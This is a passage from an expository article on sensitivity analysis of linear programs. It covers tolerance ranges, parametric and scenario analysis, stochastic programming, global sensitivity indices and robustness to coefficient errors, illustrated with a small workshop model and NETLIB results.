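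Knowing one estimate more precisely can raise the tolerance considerably. If the workshop is sure that A earns exactly 5, the other two profits can each be wrong by up to 22.7%. Wendell and Chen's example has four activities, two constraints and a tolerance of 8.47%. If the profit of the first activity, estimated at 12, is certain to lie between 11.5 and 12.5, the tolerance rises to 12.93%. If that profit is exactly 12, the tolerance rises to 17.24%. Because the method also identifies the combination of errors that would first make the plan suboptimal, the analyst knows which estimates to improve.

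Its main weakness is that the tolerance is often at or near zero in problems of moderate or large size. Such problems tend to have other bases that are as good as the optimal one, or nearly as good, so a tiny error is enough to change the ranking. Wendell and Chen review several remedies, one of which is to drop the requirement that all the percentages be equal. Filippi's algorithm expands the ranges together until some of them reach a limit, fixes those, and continues expanding the others. In the workshop, decreases in A and increases in C reach their limit first, at 11.1%, and the remaining limits can expand to 18.5%. The plan then remains optimal for any combination of profits with A between 4.44 and 5.93, C between 3.26 and 4.44, and B at 4.74 or less.

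Another approach is to measure how far the current plan could fall short of the best one, rather than whether it stays optimal. *Tolerance Sensitivity and Optimality Bounds in Linear Programming* considers errors beyond the tolerance, for which Wendell and Chen describe a measure called the maximum regret. This is the most by which the best plan could outperform the current one if every profit stays within a given percentage of its recorded value. In the workshop, the maximum regret is zero for errors up to 11.1%. At 20%, the worst case has A at 4 and C at 4.8, where making 6 of C would earn 28.8 and the current plan earns 27.2, a regret of 1.6. A manager would probably find it more useful to know that a plan worth 26 could fall short of the best by 1.6 than that it might no longer be optimal. The calculation is easy for small percentages, but for large ones it comes close to listing every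 corner.

Both the tolerance and the regret depend on the percentage the analyst considers plausible. If the analyst believes the accounts are accurate to 10%, a tolerance of 11.1% covers the errors they expect, but not a typing error that puts a profit 60% too high.

### Why constraint coefficients are harder

A range for a constraint coefficient is easy to find if its activity is not in the plan. The labour time of B, for example, appears only in B's reduced cost, and it would have to fall from 2 hours to 0.89 before B became worth making.

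If the activity is in the plan, its coefficients are part of the matrix M, and changing one of them changes both the quantities and the prices. Zuidwijk (2005), in *Linear Parametric Sensitivity Analysis of the Constraint Coefficient Matrix in Linear Programs*, lists the conditions for the basis to stay optimal: M must remain invertible, the quantities must not become negative, and the reduced costs must keep the right sign. These conditions are no longer linear in the changed coefficient, because the inverse of M depends on it.

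Let q be the labour time per unit of C, which is 1 hour in the record. For the basis of A and C in the flawed model, we get

A = 4 − 2/(2q − 1), C = 4/(2q − 1), value = 20 + 6/(2q − 1).

As q falls, the price of machine time reaches zero at q = 0.8, before the matrix stops being invertible at q = 0.5, where a unit of C uses the two resources in the same proportion as a unit of A. B becomes worth making when q rises to 3.5. The labour time of C can therefore range from 0.8 to 3.5 hours, but the plan and the prices both change within that range.

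The curve also makes extrapolation unreliable. At the rate found earlier, 12 per hour of labour time, the value would be 14 at q = 2. The actual value is 22, because the workshop makes less of C and more of A as C requires more labour.

Zuidwijk derived explicit formulas for the optimal value in the general case, as ratios of polynomials whose coefficients come from the eigenvalues of matrices built from M. Derval and colleagues note that the degree of these polynomials is as high as the number of constraints, so they can be solved only approximately for large models. They call computing optimal values under such changes a "largely unresolved question". They also point out that any change in the objective or the right-hand sides can be rewritten as a change in the constraint matrix, but not the other way round, so changes to constraint coefficients are the more general case as well as the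 harder one.

This helps explain why standard reports leave out constraint coefficients. The omission is unfortunate for anyone looking for errors, because an understated resource requirement, unlike a wrong profit figure, can make a plan impossible to carry out.

The tolerance approach covers part of the gap. *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis of Matrix Coefficients in Linear Programming* extends it to all the coefficients in one column or one row of the matrix. In the flawed model, the tolerance for C's column is 14.3%, so if C's machine time and labour time are both within 14.3% of their recorded values, the best plan still makes A and C and uses all the hours, although the quantities may change. At the limit, with C's machine time at 3.43 hours and its labour time at 0.86 hours, the quantity of A reaches zero.

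### Following the optimum along a path

Holder (2010), in *Parametric LP Analysis*, describes parametric linear programming as nearly as old as linear programming itself. The simplest parametric analysis varies one number. If we raise the profit of C from 0 to 6 and keep all other data at their recorded values, the workshop goes through three plans.

| Profit of C | Best plan | Optimal value | Slope |
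|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.75 | 3 of A, 1.5 of B | 21 | 0 |
| 2.75 to 5 | 2 of A, 4 of C | 10 + 4c | 4 |
| 5 to 6 | 6 of C | 6c | 6 |

A simplex solver can produce this table without restarting at each value of c. With c at 0, the basis is A and B, and the reduced cost of C is 2.75 − c. This reaches zero at c = 2.75, the first breakpoint, where C enters the basis. Each unit of C replaces 0.25 of A and 0.375 of B. B reaches zero first, after 4 units of C, and leaves the basis. The new plan is 2 of A and 4 of C. The range of this basis ends at c = 5, where machine time becomes worthless. Above that value, leaving machine hours idle improves the objective, and A reaches zero after 6 idle hours. In general, the procedure finds the end of the current range, exchanges one basic variable for another and repeats. Derval and colleagues credit Gass and Saaty with a modified simplex method of this kind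 for changes in the objective.

The path can also change several numbers in fixed proportions, which is useful when they have a common cause. *The LP Procedure* (1999), in the manual for the statistical software SAS, gives an example from oil blending. For each rise of 1 in the price of light Arabian crude, the analyst expects heavy Arabian crude to rise by 1.2 and Brega crude by 1.5, and plans to charge 1 more for jet fuel. The production plan remains optimal until the price of light crude has risen by 4.16 or fallen by 29.73 from its starting value of 175. Separate ranges for the five prices would not have shown this asymmetry, because each range is calculated with the other four prices fixed.

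Suppose a mistake in the workshop's accounts has inflated the profits of A and C by the same percentage. Both profits could then fall by 45% together before B became worth making. When the errors are independent, the plan is safe only up to 11.1%. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about how the errors are related. An analyst who knows where the numbers came from can therefore choose a much more informative path than one who only has the model.

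### The shape of the value function

For any fixed plan, the workshop's profit is a straight line in c, with a slope equal to the quantity of C. The optimal value at each c is the height of the highest line, so it is a convex, piecewise linear function whose slope never decreases as c rises. Raising a product's profit therefore never makes the workshop produce less of it. The lecture slides *Sensitivity Analysis for LPs* give the corresponding theorem for minimization, where the optimal cost is the lowest of the lines and therefore concave, and where the slope again equals the optimal plan if that plan is unique.

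The same picture shows the loss from using a wrong profit for C. The plan of 2 of A and 4 of C earns 10 + 4c when the true profit of C is c, and the loss is the gap between this line and the highest one (1 at the true profit of 2.5). The gap is small near a breakpoint, so a small error that is just enough to change the chosen plan loses very little.

For right-hand sides the shape is reversed. By strong duality, the optimal value is the lowest total bill at any acceptable prices, and for fixed prices the bill is a straight line in the number of hours. The lowest of several lines is concave. If we raise machine time from zero in the flawed model, each hour is at first worth 4/3, because the workshop has labour to spare and makes only C. From 18 to 36 hours each one is worth 1/3, and beyond 36 it is worth nothing. These are the familiar diminishing returns of economics. (When the aim is to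 minimize cost, the function is convex.)

Monteiro and Mehrotra (1996), in *A general parametric analysis approach and its implication to sensitivity analysis*, give a procedure for right-hand sides that does not need a basis. It suits interior-point methods, which need not stop at a corner. The procedure alternates between two linear programs. One finds how far the right-hand side can move while the current shadow prices remain optimal. The other finds which of the sets of prices optimal at that point applies beyond it. Starting from 24 machine hours in the flawed model, the current prices remain optimal up to 36 hours, where the plan is 6 of A. At 36 hours, a machine hour can have any price from 0 to 1/3. The lowest price applies to additional hours, so the optimal value stays constant beyond this point. The prices with a machine-hour price of 0 remain optimal however many hours we add,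 so the procedure stops.

Convexity also helps an analyst whose solver reports only the optimal plan. In the workshop example, solving at c = 0 and c = 6 gives two plans whose values follow the lines 21 and 6c. These lines cross at c = 3.5, where solving again gives a value of 24 and a new plan with the line 10 + 4c. This line crosses the other two at c = 2.75 and c = 5, and solving at those points gives no higher value. These five solutions determine the whole function from c = 0 to c = 6, because a convex function can't rise above the lines between the solved points.

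This shortcut does not work for constraint coefficients. As the labour time of C rises from zero, the optimal value stays at 32 up to 0.75 hours, drops steeply, and then levels off at 21 from 3.5 hours. That curve is neither convex nor concave, so a few solved points do not determine the rest.

### How many breakpoints there can be

The workshop has only six corners, so it cannot have many breakpoints, but a large model can. Murty proved in *Computational complexity of parametric linear programming* (1980) that the number of breakpoints can grow exponentially. According to *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, some linear programs with n variables have 2ⁿ linear segments over the parameter's interval when a single parameter of the objective changes. With 30 variables, that is more than a billion segments. The same can happen when the parameter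 changes the right-hand sides. *Complexity of Some Parametric Integer and Network Programming Problems* credits Zadeh with a similar result.

Murty's result concerns the worst case for the complete function. Finding the two breakpoints nearest to the recorded data takes no more work than computing a range, and an analyst who suspects an error of a certain size can stop tracing once the path covers it. But the result means that no general method can guarantee a full list of the optimal plans in a reasonable time, because the list may be too long.

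### A continuous value and a plan that jumps

At c = 2.75 the optimal value changes slope but stays continuous, while the optimal plan jumps from 0 to 4 units of C. Berge's maximum theorem describes both behaviours. If the objective is continuous, and the set of feasible choices is never empty and changes continuously with the data, then the optimal value also changes continuously. The optimal choices satisfy a weaker condition: if the data change a little, every new optimal choice is close to some choice that was optimal before.

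The optimal set can still jump. When C earns exactly 2.75, the plan with A and B and the plan with A and C both earn 21, as does every mixture of the two. If C earns slightly less, only the plan with A and B is optimal, and if it earns slightly more, only the plan with A and C is. Each was already optimal at 2.75, as the theorem requires, but the other solutions that were optimal there no longer are. The theorem does not depend on linearity, so it also applies to objectives that a neural network has learned.

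*Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* describes the reverse pattern for right-hand sides. In the flawed workshop, as machine time passes 18 hours, the plan moves gradually away from 6 of C, but the price of a machine hour drops at once from 4/3 to 1/3.

A small change in a constraint coefficient can make even the optimal value jump, because the set of feasible choices need not change continuously. Suppose we maximize x, which may lie between 0 and 1, subject to λx ≤ 0. The optimal value is 1 if λ is zero, but 0 for any positive λ. The optimal value can also grow without limit. In one of Zuidwijk's examples, it equals (3 + λ)/(1 − λ) for λ between −1 and 1, so it rises from 3 at λ = 0 to 39 at λ = 0.9 and tends to infinity as λ approaches 1.

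Accepting near-optimal plans removes the jumps caused by changing profits. *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* proves that the set of plans within a fixed distance of the best value changes continuously with the objective, however small that distance is. If the workshop accepts any plan within 0.1 of the optimum, it can make up to 1 unit of C when C earns 2.65, up to 2 units when it earns 2.70, and up to 4 when it earns 2.725. The paper argues that insisting on exact optimality often has no practical meaning, since data and solvers are never exact.

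Near the breakpoint, however, the tolerance admits plans as different as 1.5 of B with no C and 4 of C with no B, so the workshop still has to pick one. The tolerance also doesn't help with constraint coefficients, where the paper finds that jumps can remain even among nearly optimal plans.

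## Scenario testing

Scenario testing replaces the whole set of data, whereas ranging and parametric analysis change one number at a time or move several along a chosen path. A scenario for the workshop might combine lower profits on all three products with fewer labour hours and a slower machine.

Analysts use the term "scenario testing" for two procedures. Some solve the model again for every scenario and compare the optimal plans, which shows what the workshop should do if it knows the scenario in advance. Others keep one plan and calculate what it would earn in every scenario, which shows how a plan the workshop has already chosen would perform.

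### Re-solving and re-evaluating

Suppose the workshop's manager doubts the recorded profit of C and asks for results at 4, 3 and 2.5, with all other data unchanged.

| Profit of C | Best plan | Value of the best plan | Value of 2 of A and 4 of C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 of A, 4 of C | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of A, 4 of C | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 3 of A, 1.5 of B | 21 | 20 | 1 |

Re-solving produces the third column. If C earns 2.5, the plan the workshop intends to carry out would earn 20. The 21 in the third column comes from a different plan, which the workshop would adopt only if it knew that C earned 2.5. A manager who saw only that column might wrongly conclude that the workshop will earn at least 21 whatever C is worth.

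Let x be the chosen plan and d the true data. Re-solving gives V(d), the most that any plan could earn under d, and re-evaluating gives f(x, d), what the chosen plan earns under d. Planning with the wrong number costs the workshop V(d) − f(x, d). Re-solving alone supplies the benchmark but cannot show this loss, however many scenarios an analyst tries, because V(d) does not depend on x.

Re-evaluating a plan requires a rule for what happens when the plan breaks a limit. Re-solving doesn't, because every re-solved plan is feasible in its own scenario. For example, the understated machine time for C led to a plan of 3 units of A and 3 of C, which the workshop does not have enough machine hours to finish. If the workshop then made one unit less of C, or half a unit less of A, it would earn 20, which is 1 less than the best plan would earn under the correct data. If it had promised all six units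 to customers, the loss could be much larger.

### A furniture company with uncertain demand

Higle and Wallace (2003), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, adapted a textbook problem to show how much the two procedures can differ. The fictional Dakota Furniture Company makes desks, tables and chairs. The lumber and labour for a desk cost $42.40, and the desk sells for $60. A table costs $27.80 to make and sells for $40. A chair costs $10.60 to make and sells for $10. The company can buy as much lumber and labour as it likes, so only demand limits its sales.

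Demand has three scenarios, low, most likely and high, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Average demand is 150 desks, 125 tables and 300 chairs. The optimal plan in a linear program that uses these averages is to make 150 desks, 125 tables and no chairs, for a profit of $4,165.

This advice is extremely stable by the usual tests. Making as many desks and tables as will sell, and no chairs, stays optimal at every level of demand, so ranging would set no limit on any of the three demand figures. The table compares re-solving with keeping the plan of 150 desks and 125 tables.

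| Demand | Desks and tables wanted | Profit if Dakota re-solves | Profit of the fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 and 20 | 1,124 | −6,035 |
| Most likely | 150 and 110 | 3,982 | 3,565 |
| High | 250 and 250 | 7,450 | 4,165 |
| Average | | 4,165 | 865 |

If demand is low, the company spends 9,835 dollars on production and takes in 3,800, a loss of 6,035. If demand is high, it sells everything it made but can't meet the extra demand, so it earns only the forecast profit of 4,165. The fixed plan never earns more than that, and on average it earns about a fifth as much. Re-solving the model for each scenario doesn't reveal the possible loss, because none of the resulting profits is negative.

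The average of the re-solved profits equals the original forecast, which could easily reassure an analyst who confused the two procedures. In general, the forecast is at least as high as that average because the optimal value is a concave function of the right-hand sides. Higle and Wallace point out that replacing uncertain right-hand sides with their averages gives an optimistic value.

They then built two models that follow the order in which Dakota makes its decisions. In one, the company must produce everything before it learns the demand. The model is used to find the single production plan that earns the most on average across all three scenarios, with sales in each limited to demand. This method, called stochastic programming, optimizes over several possible futures at once, usually with assigned probabilities. The best plan is to make 50 desks and 110 tables, which earns an average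 of $1,142.

We can check these quantities by calculating what one more unit would bring in. A 51st desk sells unless demand is low, so it brings in 0.7 × 60 = 42 dollars on average and costs 42.40. A 21st table brings in 0.7 × 40 = 28 dollars on average and costs 27.80, so it is just worth making, as is each further table up to the 110th. The 111th sells only if demand is high, so it brings in 12 dollars on average.

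In the other model, Dakota buys lumber and labour before it knows the demand but decides afterwards what to make. It buys enough for 80 desks and 110 tables. If demand is low, it makes 50 desks, 20 tables and 200 chairs. A chair loses 60 cents when the company has to buy the materials for it, but once the materials and labour are paid for, making a chair recovers 10 dollars. This option raises the average profit to 1,730 dollars. In a season of low demand, Dakota loses 650 dollars, compared with 1,378 under the plan of 50 desks and 110 tables.

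The first of these two plans is itself sensitive to the probability of low demand. If that probability were 0.29 instead of 0.3, an extra desk would bring in 42.60 dollars and the best plan would jump from 50 desks to 150. At the stated probabilities, making 150 desks and 110 tables would reduce the average profit by only 40 dollars, but in a season of low demand it would lose 5,618 dollars instead of 1,378. Stochastic programming corrects the treatment of uncertainty, but its users still have to estimate data that can change the plan abruptly, and plans with similar average profits can differ greatly in risk.

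### Why a stable basis does not make a plan safe

Wallace (2000) argues in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that the stability of a linear program's optimal basis has little to do with finding the best decision when the parameters are uncertain. Wallace criticizes the customary view that a decision maker is fairly safe in using a solution if its basis stays optimal over a large region, and that if the region is small, parametric programming supplies alternative solutions to test.

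In Dakota's case, each re-solved model assumes that the company knows the demand when it decides, so the resulting plan has no protection against being wrong. The plan of 50 desks and 110 tables is optimal in none of the three scenarios, so choosing the best of the three re-solved plans would miss it. It combines the number of desks for low demand with the number of tables for the most likely demand, because an unsold desk is a worse risk than an unsold table.

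Averaging the re-solved plans does not help either, because their probability-weighted average is exactly 150 desks and 125 tables, the plan that can lose 6,035 dollars. A parametric analysis of demand would pass through 50 desks and 110 tables, but nothing in its output would distinguish that combination from the others. It would also never produce a plan that includes chairs, however finely demand was varied, because chairs are worth making only after the company has bought resources for something else.

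According to Higle and Wallace, sensitivity analysis works when the company will learn the uncertain numbers before it has to decide anything. Re-solving then shows in advance how the company would respond to each outcome. In all other cases, they write, one cannot count on the analysis to measure the effect of uncertainty.

### Numbers that are already wrong

Furniture demand is uncertain because customers have not yet decided what to buy, but the profit of C already has a true value, 2.5, which someone could find in the accounts. Part of Wallace's argument still applies, since an analyst may have to choose a plan without knowing whether the workshop's recorded profit is right. The plan's stability near the recorded value does not show whether that value is right.

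If the workshop fixes its quantities in advance and wants the highest average profit, uncertain unit profits do not require a compromise plan. Total profit is linear in the unit profits, so a plan's average profit equals its profit calculated with the average unit profits. An ordinary linear program with these averages as objective coefficients therefore finds the best plan. This shortcut fails when hours or demand are uncertain, because an excess and a shortage have different consequences.

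Suppose the manager believes there is a probability p that C earns 2.5 instead of the recorded 4. The plan with A and C then earns 26 − 6p on average, and the plan with A and B earns 21, so the plan with A and C is better unless p exceeds 5/6. The threshold is high because making C wrongly costs only 1, while leaving it out wrongly would cost 5. A doubtful figure can therefore be worth checking even when the doubt does not justify changing the plan. If p is 0.1, checking before production saves 0.1 on average.

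The saving recurs with every production run. Dakota's bad seasons alternate with good ones, so the average is a fair guide over many seasons. A wrong record doesn't average out, and the workshop loses 1 each time it carries out the plan until somebody corrects the figure. After the correction, an ordinary linear program gives the right answer again.

### The practical case for simple analysis

The agricultural economist David Pannell argues in *Sensitivity analysis of normative economic models* (1997) that even the simplest methods of sensitivity analysis are respectable if analysts treat the results as new information for revising their beliefs about each plan. They need not calculate probabilities formally. He warns that people are unlikely to be convinced by an analysis they do not understand, which is a disadvantage of more elaborate methods.

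Pannell recognizes the difficulty that Wallace later emphasized. An optimization model normally gives one optimal result for each combination of data, whereas every plan has a range of possible profits. One of his remedies is to constrain the model to a particular plan, run it for each combination, and repeat this for other plans of interest. He notes that the model is then really doing simulation. This is the same as re-evaluating each plan, and it uses software the analyst already has.

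Pannell's examples come from MIDAS, a linear program that selects combinations of crops and livestock for representative farms in Western Australia. The most profitable plan crops 60% of the farm, but when he forced the model to use other shares, anything between 40% and 70% came within 5,000 dollars of the maximum profit. A farmer with other reasons to prefer less cropping could therefore reduce it to 40% and give up at most 5,000 dollars. Forbidding lupins, one of the crops, reduced the profit from 40,870 dollars to 24,553. Ranging cannot provide either result because both concern plans that are not optimal.

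Pannell also suggests stating the conclusion as one of four kinds of recommendation: do X; do X or Y depending on circumstances; do either, because it hardly matters; or, if in doubt, do X. The last suits cases where wrongly choosing X does little harm and wrongly choosing Y does a lot.

Applied to the workshop, this advice leads to the plan that the planted error produced. Over the scenarios of 4, 3 and 2.5 for C's profit, the plan with A and C loses at most 1 against the best plan, while the plan with A and B loses up to 5, so the recommendation would be "if in doubt, make A and C". If the analyst had only varied the recorded 4 by 20% either way, C's profit would have stayed between 3.2 and 4.8. The plan with A and C is optimal throughout that interval, so the recommendation would have been an unqualified "do it".

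Pannell tells analysts to give each number its own realistic range instead of a uniform margin of 10 or 20%. He also recommends break-even values. On one soil type in MIDAS, for example, the price of wheat would have to rise by 50% before cropping matched the profit from pasture, and the farmer can judge whether that is likely. The break-even value for C is 2.75. A manager familiar with similar products would recognize that value as realistic and therefore check the record.

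### Changing one number or all of them

The most common way to choose scenarios is to set one number to its highest and lowest plausible values while keeping the rest at their recorded values, then repeat this for each of the other numbers. Global sensitivity analysis instead varies all the numbers together over their full ranges.

One argument against changing one number at a time is geometric. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the possible data as a cube whose centre is the recorded data. Changing one number at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, and every tested point lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. With three numbers, the sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25%. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman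 model* (2025), a study of a battery model, repeats the calculation and calls this figure a very generous upper bound on the share explored, because the tested points form only a thin cross inside the sphere.

Volume alone doesn't show that an analyst has missed anything important. Saltelli and colleagues accept that if the output were linear in every number, the effects would add up and the cross would be enough. A fixed plan's total profit is linear in the profits per unit, so an analyst who wants to know only how the total responds to them can safely change them one at a time.

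Changing one profit at a time can miss a plan's loss against the best plan. Suppose the workshop plans to make 2 of A and 4 of C, but B's profit could rise from 4 to 5 and C's could fall from 4 to 3. If only one of these changes happens, the plan is still the best. If both happen, the plan earns 22, while making A and B would earn 22.5.

Global methods measure such joint effects by dividing up the variance of the output. Their basic measure is the first-order index of an input X for an output Y,

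S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance of the average output as X takes its different values. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, Saltelli derives the index by asking which number we should measure first to reduce the uncertainty in the answer as much as possible. We would like to fix X at its true value and see how much variance disappears. Since we don't know the true value, we average over all the possible ones, and S is the share of the variance we can expect to remove.

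If the four combinations of profits for B and C are equally likely, the loss is 0.5 in one of them and zero in the others, with a variance of 0.046875. The average loss is 0.25 if C earns 3 and zero if C earns 4, so the variance of this average is 0.015625. The index for C is the ratio of the second variance to the first, which is one third. By symmetry, the index for B is also one third, and the remaining third comes from their interaction. A total index adds an input's interactions to its individual share, which gives two thirds for each product.

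This ranking has the same limitation as the rates in the section on shadow prices. It depends on the ranges and probabilities the analyst supplies, and an input the analyst wrongly considers certain gets an index of zero. Saltelli quotes a warning that models can produce precise results because somebody has arbitrarily narrowed the inputs. Saltelli and colleagues add that analysts may be tempted to do this when honest ranges would make the result too vague to be useful.

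Even so, a global analysis has an advantage in finding errors. Saltelli and colleagues say that running one usually reveals a mistake in the model, because unfamiliar combinations of inputs make a faulty model crash or behave strangely. They base this on practical experience and give no counts. The claim is plausible for errors in formulas and code, but a wrong profit for C would not cause a crash, because the solver runs equally well with 4 or 2.5.

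Their audit covered 280 highly cited papers published from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas. They classed 41% of the sensitivity analyses as global and 34% as changing one input at a time, and the rest were unclear or absent. A summary table in the same paper gives a split of 58% to 42%. In business and management, only about a fifth were global. Fewer than one model in ten was demonstrably linear, so most of the simpler analyses were not guaranteed to be adequate.

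*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviewed 131 papers and also found a strong overreliance on changing one input at a time. The papers were about real options models, which value the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Dakota's freedom to switch to chairs is valuable for the same reason. In the wider literature on real options, fewer than 1% of publications mentioned global methods in the title, abstract or keywords.

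A common reason for compromise is computing time. Pannell calculates that testing every combination of eight numbers at five levels each takes 390,625 runs, or nine months at one minute per run. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) reduces computing time with emulators, which are fast statistical approximations of a slow model. It still varies one input at a time, but does so repeatedly with the other inputs fixed at different values. This can reveal some interactions, but it covers only the combinations included in those settings. Random sampling covers more of the input space with the same number of runs.

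For an optimization model, the choice between re-solving and re-evaluating matters just as much in a global analysis. If the computer finds a new optimal plan for each of a thousand random sets of data, the variance describes a thousand different plans, each suited to its own data. Re-evaluating one plan also takes much less computation, usually a few multiplications instead of a full optimization.

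### Searching for scenarios in which a plan fails

Kozlova and Yeomans point out that a few hand-picked scenarios may miss the one that matters, and that when several inputs change together, the results don't show which input was responsible. An analyst can avoid both problems by starting from the failure and looking for the data that cause it.

One method is Monte Carlo filtering. The analyst runs the model with many random sets of data, sorts the runs into successes and failures, and compares the inputs in the two groups. If an input has a clearly different distribution among the failures, that input helps explain the failures. The analyst can use a standard statistical test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

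In the workshop example, the plan to make 2 of A and 4 of C is held fixed and counts as failing whenever another plan would earn more. If C's profit varies evenly between 2 and 5, B's varies evenly between 3.5 and 4.5, and A's stays at 5, the plan fails in a quarter of cases. C's profit averages 2.38 in the failures and 3.87 in the successes, while B's averages are almost the same, at 4.04 and 3.99. From this comparison, an analyst can correctly identify C's profit as the one to examine. If C's range had started at 3 instead of 2, the plan would never have failed, and there would have been no failures to compare with the successes.

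We can also search deliberately rather than at random, for example for the smallest percentage error, equal in size for each of the three profits, at which the plan earns at least 1 less than a rival plan. The worst case for a given rival raises the profit of every product with higher output in the rival plan and lowers the profit of every product with lower output.

| Rival plan | Error needed | A | B | C |
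|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of C | 16.7% | 4.17 | no effect | 4.67 |
| 3 of A, 1.5 of B | 22.2% | 6.11 | 4.89 | 3.11 |

The search first finds a failure in which C is worth more than its recorded profit and the workshop should make only C. An analyst who stopped there would worry about undervaluing C, when the record overvalues it. The second row shows the correct rival plan and correctly lowers C's profit, but it attributes the loss to all three profits when it comes from only one. Looking for the mildest failure against each rival plan is therefore safer than accepting the first failure found.

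## How well the diagnostics catch errors in the numbers

None of the diagnostics showed that the workshop's product C earns 2.5 instead of the recorded 4, although several drew attention to C. How much this helps depends on how an analyst reads the output.

### The verdict on the planted error

According to the ranging report for the flawed model, C's profit can fall to 2.75, 31% below the recorded figure, before the plan of 2 of A and 4 of C stops being optimal. An analyst who trusts the record to within 10% expects C to earn between 3.6 and 4.4 and accepts the plan, while one who checks the accounts finds a profit of 2.5 and rejects it. Both have read the report correctly, because ranging measures how large an error must be to change the optimal plan but doesn't show whether the record contains one.

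The break-even value of 2.75 is correct because it depends on the profits of A and B and on the hours, all of which are right. A ranging report for the corrected model would contain the same 2.75, but as an upper limit on C's profit instead of a lower one. The safety margin is misleading because it is measured from the suspect number, so it grows with the error. In each row of the following table, C's true profit is 2.5.

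| Recorded profit of C | Plan chosen | Lower end of the range | Margin below the record | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.80 | 2 of A, 4 of C | 2.75 | 2% | 1 |
| 4.00 | 2 of A, 4 of C | 2.75 | 31% | 1 |
| 4.90 | 2 of A, 4 of C | 2.75 | 44% | 1 |
| 25.00 | 6 of C | 5.00 | 80% | 6 |

Most analysts would check a figure with a margin of 2%. The slipped decimal point in the last row does the most damage and has the widest margin. (It would probably not survive long, since nobody would believe a forecast of 150 from a workshop that usually earns about 20.)

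It is therefore better to ask the manager whether C earns at least 2.75, without mentioning the recorded profit. Asking whether the profit could be 31% below the record makes the recorded figure the starting point.

The other diagnostics also needed information from outside the model. The tolerance and Monte Carlo filtering pointed to a problem only if the analyst already considered a large error plausible. The shadow price of 3 for a labour hour might have seemed odd to a manager who knew what an hour of overtime usually brings in, but a solver cannot make that comparison.

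### Ninety linear programs with slightly wrong coefficients

The planted error is large and affects one profit. Small errors spread over many constraint coefficients are more common, and they can make a plan impossible to carry out. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs from industry and universities.

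Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had no record of which numbers in the problems they tested were estimates, so they judged by appearance. A coefficient such as 8.598819 probably describes a technical process and is unlikely to be exact, whereas a coefficient of 1 probably belongs to the structure of the problem. Under the rule they explain in *Robust optimization* (2002), they treated every coefficient in an equation as exact, as well as any inequality coefficient equal to a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. They treated all other inequality coefficients as uncertain. They then kept the optimal plan from the solver CPLEX 6.2 fixed, changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%, and measured how badly the plan violated the constraints.

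In 13 of the 90 problems, the plan violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The violation exceeded 100% in 6 of these 13 and reached 210,000% in a problem called PILOT4 (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009).

The study probably understates the problem by treating all equations as exact, since some of them must contain measured numbers. It may also overstate the problem, because some of the untidy coefficients may have been exact. It tested only one optimal plan per problem, and where several plans are equally good, another might have held up better. NETLIB is also not a random sample of the models that companies use. The 13 problems show that such fragility occurs in realistic models, but 14% is not a reliable estimate of how often it occurs in practice.

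### How an error of 0.1% becomes 450%

PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. In constraint number 372, a sum of terms has to reach at least 23.387. Ben-Tal and colleagues print all its coefficients and the quantities in the optimal plan. Multiplying them out gives

104,958.3 − 53,660.8 − 24,404.4 − 10,405.4 − 6,842.9 − 5,560.3 − 4,036.3 − 24.8 = 23.4.

The plan meets the requirement exactly, but only because two quantities of about 105,000 nearly cancel. The positive term has a coefficient of 1, which counts as exact. The seven negative terms have uncertain coefficients and add up to 104,935. If each of these coefficients is 0.1% too small in absolute value, the true negative terms are larger by 104.9 in total. The sum then misses the requirement by 104.9, about 450% of 23.4. (The 2002 article gives 0.01% as the error behind this figure, but the arithmetic supports the 0.1% in the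 book.)

The seven errors are unlikely to all act in the same direction, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew each error independently and uniformly from −0.1% to 0.1%. The plan violated the constraint in half the cases, and in 18% of cases the shortfall exceeded 150% of the requirement.

Both results follow from the terms above. The plan meets the constraint exactly, so any symmetric error breaks it half the time. An error spread evenly over ±0.1% has a standard deviation of 0.1%/√3. If the errors in the seven terms are independent, the whole sum has a standard deviation of 35, or 150% of the requirement, so the shortfall should exceed 150% in roughly a sixth of cases. The book also reports a mean violation of 125%, which is only possible as an average over the cases in which the plan fails.

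Expressing a shortfall as a percentage of the right-hand side can exaggerate the practical damage. If the constraint is a contract to deliver 23.4 units, a shortfall of 105 means that the plant delivers nothing and has to buy in more. If it is an internal balance backed by some stock, the same 105 might be only 0.1% of a flow of 105,000 and go unnoticed. The study treats every constraint as if the user could not relax it, and the published percentages do not separate the two cases.

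### A check for cancelling terms

One sum exposes this kind of fragility. For each constraint, add up the absolute sizes of all the terms with uncertain coefficients and divide by the right-hand side:

K = Σ |a_j · x_j| / |b|.

If every uncertain coefficient can be wrong by a fraction ε, the plan can violate the constraint by up to ε · K of its right-hand side. For constraint 372, K is about 4,490, so errors of 0.1% can cause a violation of roughly 450%. In the workshop, all the coefficients are positive, so K is 1 for a fully used resource, and errors of 0.1% in the hours per unit can violate a limit by up to 0.1%.

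With errors of only 0.01%, constraint 372 could be violated by at most 45%, so PILOT4's violation of 210,000% must come from another constraint. The terms of that constraint must add up, in absolute value, to at least 21 million times its right-hand side. Once the model has been solved, computing K takes one pass through the coefficients and no further optimization.

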